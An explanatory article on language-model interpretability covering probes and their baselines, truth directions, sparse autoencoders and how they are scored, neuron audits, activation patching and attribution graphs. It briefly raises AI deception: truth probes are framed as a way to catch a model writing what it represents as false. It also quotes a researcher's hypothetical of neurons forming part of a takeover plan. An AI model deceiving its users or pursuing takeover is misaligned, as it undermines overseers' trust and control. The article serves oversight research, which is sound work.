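Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block at full price, which is $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain after every block, and the total cost is

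$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those $t_i$ labels. With 45 tags, each label costs about 5.5 bits at the start. Once the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.95, a label costs 0.07 bits. If the activations have a simple pattern, the probe finds it early and most of the labels are cheap. A list of random tags stays expensive for much longer, because the probe has to learn it word by word.

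On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones. The description lengths were further apart, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. The two measures disagreed on the embeddings that ELMo starts from, which ignore context. The probe was less accurate on real tags than on random ones (93.7% against 96.3%), so its selectivity was negative, yet the real tags still took fewer bits (173,000 against 302,000). Description length was also stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy was not. However, description length does not show whether the model uses the pattern.

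### Labels that follow from the wording

A probe can pass these tests and still owe its score to something trivial in the text. If every negative review in a dataset contains the word "awful", a probe can get a perfect score by detecting that one word. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for this by training classifiers on surface features of the text alone, such as short strings of letters or words, without the model. He calls their score the floor. What matters is how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

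$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where the ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input. For published language-model probes Garg sets it to 1, so a probe that scores 0.8 over a floor of 0.6 has covered half the room.

Some well-known results hold up better than others when probes are compared with classifiers that see only the text. One study reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Text-only classifiers got 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them. Another study reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. Spelling alone accounts for 61% of the variation in coordinates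 worldwide, and the probes accounted for 63% to 77% of the rest. Within New York City, the probes did no better than spelling. These text-only baselines depend on the classifiers that Garg chose, and a stronger text classifier could raise them.

### Removing a property

Information can also be encoded and not used, as with the probe-only features in Gemma that had little effect on its True/False answers. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test for use by making the model "forget" a property. A researcher trains a linear probe with direction $w$ and deletes that direction from every activation:

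$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher deletes that direction too and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then finishes its run from the edited activations. If its outputs don't change, it probably wasn't using the property in any form that a linear probe could read at that layer.

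A change in the output is harder to interpret, because deleting any direction does some damage. A fair test therefore compares the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting $w$ also removes any other information that lies along it. In the two-number example above, erasing the difference-of-means direction would delete the whole first number, which rises with sentence length as well as with truth. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that probing classifiers are unreliable for removing concepts.

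### Truth probes

Truth is a useful test case because a probe that could read it reliably might reveal when a model writes something it represents as false. Poulis and colleagues trace the early claims that probes can detect truth to 2023. Azaria and Mitchell separated true from false statements with small neural networks, Li and colleagues with linear classifiers, and Burns and colleagues without truth labels. Marks and Tegmark then reported that linear probes trained on one topic worked on others.

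Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2024 that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. A classifier that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may have learned only that the two names often appear together.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation the same year. They modelled the activation for a statement as roughly

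$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ represents truth in general, while $t_P$ reverses under negation. For ordinary statements, the difference between the true and false averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. For negated statements the difference is $2(t_G - t_P)$. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

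$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

When $t_G$ is the longer vector, the probe works on negated statements. When $t_P$ is longer, it gets them backwards.

Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes in one model. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. Probes trained on ordinary statements at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new ordinary statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated and the probes transferred well. The earlier groups may therefore have disagreed partly because they examined different layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the choice of model also matters, probably more than the type of probe.

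Transfer to new topics is the best evidence that truth probes detect more than wording. Garg's text classifiers got 97% to 99% within datasets of statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty", so a probe's success there is little evidence that it detects anything else. But when he trained the classifiers on those number statements and tested them on Spanish–English translations, they fell to 49%, about chance. The published probes got 97% on the same transfer. Word patterns from the number statements don't help with the translations, so the probes must have picked up something that the two topics share.

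*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer model to show one way that a model trained only to predict text could learn to represent truth. In its training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so keeping track of truth helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If large models learn the same way, a truth direction might track whether a passage is generally reliable, which is related to, but not the same as, whether a single sentence is true.

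The same probes do much worse when the truth of a statement depends on several steps. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires the same kind of knowledge as the simple statements, plus counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities got an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five got 0.82. The model did encode something about the answer, but not along the same direction. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues didn't look at the models' own answers, so some low scores may just mean that the model hadn't worked out the result. (Comparing probes with stated answers raises problems of its own.)

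The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Adding an instruction like this also helped some probes transfer. Those trained on two-operation equations went from weak results on factual statements to an average AUROC of 0.96. All of these results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

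*Social Priors* (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and its results show why a high AUROC may not be enough for practical use. The paper fitted one truth direction and applied it unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.96. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of the statements that should not be flagged, the probe typically caught just half of the statements it was meant to flag. When the threshold allowed 5% to be wrongly flagged, the probe typically caught 76%.

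### Common, unlikely and impossible events

A false statement can still describe a possible event. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent the difference between possible and impossible events. They used four categories: probable (chilling a drink using ice), improbable (using snow), impossible (using fire) and inconceivable (using "yesterday"). The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which found that people distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

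Lepori and colleagues used differences of means: they took pairs of sentences that differed only in their ending, subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the results to get a direction for each pair of categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two sentences lay further along the direction. They chose the layer by cross-validation on the original sentences, then tested the directions on three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions worked at least as well as the probability that the model assigned to each sentence, and better than random directions. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) puts the accuracy for the closest categories, such as improbable and impossible, at roughly 85%. Guessing would get 50% because the test compares two sentences, and sorting single sentences into four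 categories would be harder.

Here too, the directions might reflect wording rather than conceivability, but some of the test pairs guard against this. For example, "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words. In other pairs, the inconceivable sentence has the more fitting vocabulary. One such sentence has a microscope funding scientific research, while its conceivable counterpart has a traveller funding it. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on pairs like these, but the directions still separated them reliably.

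The study also compared the activations with human disagreement. Lepori and colleagues represented each sentence by its positions along three of the directions, and trained a logistic regression on those three numbers to predict what share of people had put the sentence in each category. They tested it on sentences left out of the training. Here are some of their examples from a survey that asked whether an event was possible.

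| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions track the change in opinion, while sentence probability barely does. Across all the sentences, the directions also predicted people's responses better than the other baselines. However, the percentages come from a regression trained on human answers, so they show only that the activations contain enough information to predict where people will disagree. They don't show that the model itself is 50% sure when people are evenly split.

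Whether the models use these directions is less clear. Lepori and colleagues added multiples of them to the residual stream of two small models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". When it was pushed towards "impossible", its completions included "telescope" and "microscope". The method failed in other cases. For example, Llama-3.2-3B still completed a sentence about hitting a ball with "bat" when pushed towards "inconceivable". On average, the completions became less likely in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, but a large enough push in almost any direction might make a model's text less likely. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and a comparison with equally strong random pushes would make it more convincing.

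## Are the features found inside a model real?

A probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. To learn what else a model represents, researchers try to break its activations into meaningful parts without using labels. Single neurons, the pattern detectors in the feed-forward blocks, are the obvious parts to start with, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

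### More concepts than dimensions

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call neurons with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. Neurons in language models also seemed hard to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

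The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space and has more concepts than the space has dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $n$. *What are polysemantic neurons* notes that it is unclear whether networks get close to that number, since they have to compute with their concepts as well as store them.

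Suppose a model has to fit five concepts into two dimensions, and spaces their directions 72° apart. When one concept is active at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and the other two give −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are active together, their sum points exactly at the concept between them. That concept reads 0.62 and the two active ones read 0.19 each, so the threshold picks out an inactive concept and misses both active ones. The scheme therefore works only if concepts are rarely active at the same time. This is plausible for text, since any one sentence involves few of the concepts a model represents.

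If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons must respond to several concepts (polysemanticity). But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. For example, one concept might raise the activity of two neurons, while a second concept raises the first neuron's activity and lowers the second's. Both neurons then respond to both concepts. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem.

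### From an activation to a labelled feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

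In the original design, $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is its strength. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\,\big],$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. The penalty matters because a large dictionary can produce the same activation in many ways. In the five-concept example, the SAE could rebuild a single active concept from its own direction at strength 1, which costs $\lambda$, or from its two neighbours at strength 1.62 each, which costs $3.24\lambda$. Newer designs limit the features more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest for each token, BatchTopK shares that budget across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each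 feature.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic later did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet. Zvi's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports that individual neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were harder to interpret than features.

The public library Neuronpedia has a page for feature 585 of an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. Training adjusted the direction of this feature, along with all the others, to lower the loss, and nobody chose a meaning for it. To find out what it responds to, Neuronpedia searches 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each for the ones that activate it most. GPT-4o-mini generated the label "instances of the phrase 'clean up' and related variations" from such examples.

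A feature's label is a guess and needs testing on other texts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a language model up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activate each feature and ask for a description. They then give a second model the description and 100 test texts, 50 of which activate the feature, and it predicts which ones do. If it classified 48 of the activating texts and 47 of the others correctly, the score would be 0.95.

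A description can score 0.95 and still be wrong about most of the texts it picks out. Suppose the feature is active in one text in 1,000, and the description leads to the right prediction for 95% of the texts that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 ordinary texts, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the feature, but also about 5,000 that don't. The random comparison texts are also easy to reject because they rarely include near misses such as "wake up" or "tidy the room", which would show whether "clean up" is the right description. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives this sort of vagueness as one reason enthusiasm for features faded by 2025. In its example, a "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

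### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, as a model does under the superposition hypothesis. They trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

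Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. A separate test of whether the SAEs had found the true features compared each true feature with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 (counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match), and JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, found almost none either. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance.

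In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. At the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation without learning the rare features. It may therefore miss a dangerous concept that the model rarely uses. The features in this experiment were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make recovery even harder.

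### SAEs with random parts

Since a real language model has no such answer key, Korznikov and colleagues asked instead how well an SAE would score if they prevented part of it from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and built three handicapped versions as null models:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
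- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which contexts excite each feature. Training sets the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The main comparison was as follows.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
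| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Causal editing copies selected feature values from one word to another. For example, researchers copy values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

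The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen directions can still reflect a lot of learning.

The strictly frozen versions did noticeably worse on several tests. They explained 58% and 60% of the variance, and their editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.63. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. But at one sparsity setting the frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on sparse probing, at 0.70. The researchers suspect this is because, with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any given concept by chance.

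These results show that good scores are not enough to establish that features are real. Trained SAEs may still find real features, since two systems can get the same score for different reasons. The baselines' features aren't nonsense either. One responded to words for kindness, which was possible because the activations contain information about kindness. A probe could have shown this too. To call the feature real in a stronger sense, we would need evidence that the model itself treats kindness as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict against SAEs.

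In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues made the complementary comparison by training ordinary SAEs on transformers with random weights. As Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, those SAEs also scored well on the standard metrics. A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a word or a family of words. Heap and colleagues thought that some features of trained models clearly did come from learned computation, but that the usual scores couldn't be used to identify which ones.

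People could also judge features by their usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with plain probes in 2025, and Chanin (2026) cites the result in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* as one that called the quality of SAEs into question. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, where SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. The comparison with probes is slightly unfair to SAEs because probes learn from labelled examples, so a feature could be real and still classify worse than a probe trained for the job. But if someone already has labels, these results give little reason to use an SAE.

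### How good are the scores?

Chanin measured how much the metrics themselves vary by running six from SAEBench, the standard test suite, five times each on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 on description scores, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, before the difference can be distinguished from noise. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 between trained and partly random SAEs is probably real for descriptions but may be noise for probing, although Chanin's thresholds come from a different SAE.

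Two metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed badly. The first removes the features that matter most to one probe, such as a probe for one profession, and checks whether probes for other professions still work. The second starts with a probe that has learned a false association, such as that doctors are male, and measures how well removing features corrects it. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

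Chanin also trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant won with each seed, so a developer who ran the comparison once would be choosing largely by luck. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but the synthetic experiments show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the true features.

Chen found a flaw in fuzzing, a common way of scoring feature descriptions in which a language model reads a description and a short text with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small, the activating texts were cut so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token in 91.3% of cases. Chen tried answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description or the text. This rule reached a balanced accuracy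 (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. If the marks on non-activating texts were placed at random instead, the rule would get 0.880.

The flaw may have done little harm. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also preregistered a test of whether the cropping had changed which features looked well described. For 49 features, he compared scores on the stored snippets with scores on natural text cut at random points, using one commercial model as the scorer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.732, and the test did not show that the cropping had reordered the features. On natural text, the scorer's predictions correlated with the feature's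 real activity at 0.331 when it saw the right description and at 0.013 when it saw another feature's. So the descriptions carry information, though less than the published scores suggest. Korznikov and colleagues' test uses whole texts without marks, so the middle-token rule wouldn't work there.

None of these scores measures whether a feature stays active when a text is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Common features nearly always stayed active. Rare features did so 64.5% of the time when the SAE allowed 32 features per token, and 49.7% of the time when it allowed 128. With a larger allowance, more rare features sit just above the cutoff, and a small change in wording pushes them below it. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would choose the less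 stable SAE. Some rare features may track particular wordings and should switch off when those wordings change. But an extra training objective that kept active features above their nearest competitors raised the figure for rare features by 8.8 percentage points, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the SAE.

### What features can do

The best argument that features are real is that people can use them to change what a model does. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training an SAE on Llama-3-8B, labelling its features automatically and adjusting those features to change the model's outputs. Swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones in the question about Dallas is a more demanding test because the researchers could say in advance what the new answer should be.

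Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units. In the causal editing test, partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones. A training step chose which features to swap, and enough arbitrary directions together can approximate almost any change. Steering would be more convincing if trained SAE features worked clearly better than soft-frozen ones.

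When a model's features lead to a scientific discovery, other scientists can test it outside the model. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* reports that researchers found a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers inside a model trained on epigenomic data, which records chemical marks on DNA, though this is the company's own account. The biomarkers appeared as a curve in activation space rather than a single direction. Goodfire's other examples include circles for the days of the week and the months. An SAE describes activations with straight directions, so it may have to split such a circle into pieces. Each piece could have a sensible label and affect the output, and we would still have missed the structure that the model uses.

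### Are neurons interpretable after all?

Some researchers have gone back to studying individual neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published machine-written descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that these matched a human expert's on automated metrics. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so explanations that use neurons need not involve more parts.

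Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026. He now argues that almost the whole network is interpretable if one looks closely enough, Știrile ProTV reports. Cammarata helped popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons in 2020 and later started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically.

His main example is the cat-and-car neuron, which he says detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that round shapes have the opposite effect. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October accepts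 that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. In superposition, by contrast, unrelated things share neurons because they rarely occur at the same time.

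In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (each neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% his project could interpret in 2023.

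Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL use different standards. The 2023 standard required a short description to account for over half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The newer standard, "one main job", allows for offshoots and for weak activations that don't fit, so a neuron could meet it and fail the older one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the definition is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

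A determined reader might also find a common theme in anything. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and a description that elaborate could probably fit many mixtures of texts. This worry applies less to some of his other cases. One neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses, and decoding the addresses revealed more "pr" words. He couldn't have adjusted his explanation to fit text he hadn't yet decoded. A good control for the whole audit would be to mix in fake neurons, each made by combining two unrelated real ones, and count how often the auditors reported one main job for a fake.

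Cammarata describes his essay as a working hypothesis and plans a technical companion paper. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the work but says that he "may well not be right". If he is right, the original reason for building SAEs weakens, at least for the feed-forward blocks. This doesn't apply to the residual stream, because a model has no particular reason to line up its concepts with individual coordinates there.

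Nanda also worries that a reliable label for every neuron would not guarantee a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless but could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

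## Which internal computation caused the output?

A feature can have an accurate label and be active on a prompt without affecting what the model writes. To find out what did affect the output, researchers change something inside the model partway through a run and check whether the output changes. Swapping "Texas" features for "California" ones was one such test. The result depends a good deal on what they replace the original activation with and how they measure the effect.

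### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later layers may never normally receive that value. Suppose an attention head adds about 5 to some coordinate of the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers were trained with that 5 present, so replacing it with 0 could ruin the output even though the head carries almost no information about the particular prompt. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt chosen at random.

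Steering adds a vector to an activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, so it needs two prompts. For the film review, the "clean" prompt could be "The film was not good" and the "corrupted" prompt could be "The film was very good".

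1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored clean one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Let $m$ be the logit of "negative" minus the logit of "positive". The normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

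If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, then

$$R = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The recoveries of different components don't have to add up to 1, because an early component may work entirely through a later one, in which case the same effect counts toward both recoveries.

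### How the set-up changes the verdict

The same patch gets a different score on each of three reasonable metrics. The probabilities below hold if all other tokens have far lower logits.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is "negative" the top answer? (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

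The last metric, whether the answer flips, can also miss an effect. A patch that moved the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 would score 0.225 on the first metric and 0 on the last. If several heads each push the output part of the way towards "negative", a researcher who uses only the last metric may miss all of them.

The corrupted prompt matters at least as much. With "very good" as the corrupted text, patching finds components that respond to "not". With "The film was not bad", both prompts contain "not", so components that only carry the "not" have similar activations in both runs, and patching them has almost no effect. Components that recognise the text as a film review score zero in both experiments, although the model might be unable to answer without them. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that adding random noise to the embeddings could point to different parts of the model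 than swapping in different words, even for the same behaviour.

### From single edits to circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components claimed to carry out a given behaviour. Researchers usually build one by working backwards from the output. They patch every component to find those that affect the answer directly. They then patch the connections into those components to find where they get their information, and repeat this step until they reach the input. Finally, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still shows the behaviour.

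In the best-known example, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Software can now do much of the search for such circuits by removing connections that have little effect on the output.

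Whole heads are coarse units, since one head may do unrelated things on other prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to build circuits out of features instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a feed-forward block and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the block. Each feature can also contribute to later blocks. The predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$ is

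$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$.

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by using the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. That is too low for explaining individual outputs, so for each prompt they add back the difference between the original blocks' outputs and the transcoder's, as "error nodes" with no interpretation, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. This guarantees that the final outputs match exactly, but the researchers point out that the two models may still use different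 mechanisms.

With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

If a source feature has strength 2 and its connection to a target feature has weight 0.5, it adds 1 to the target's input. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

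The graphs show what information moved between words, but not why the attention heads moved it. For example, when the test model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gave the word "National" almost no influence. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected where the heads attended.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the last word, where one path would promote words that rhyme and another would promote words that make sense.

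To test whether the model had planned its rhyme, researchers changed its activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a new line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison "like a", and when they were suppressed, the model used a transition that suited "habit".

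In a control experiment, injecting a strong "green" feature at other tokens had no effect on the final word, which is evidence against the feature simply forcing out the word "green" wherever researchers put it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One published line, written with "rabbit" injected, ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

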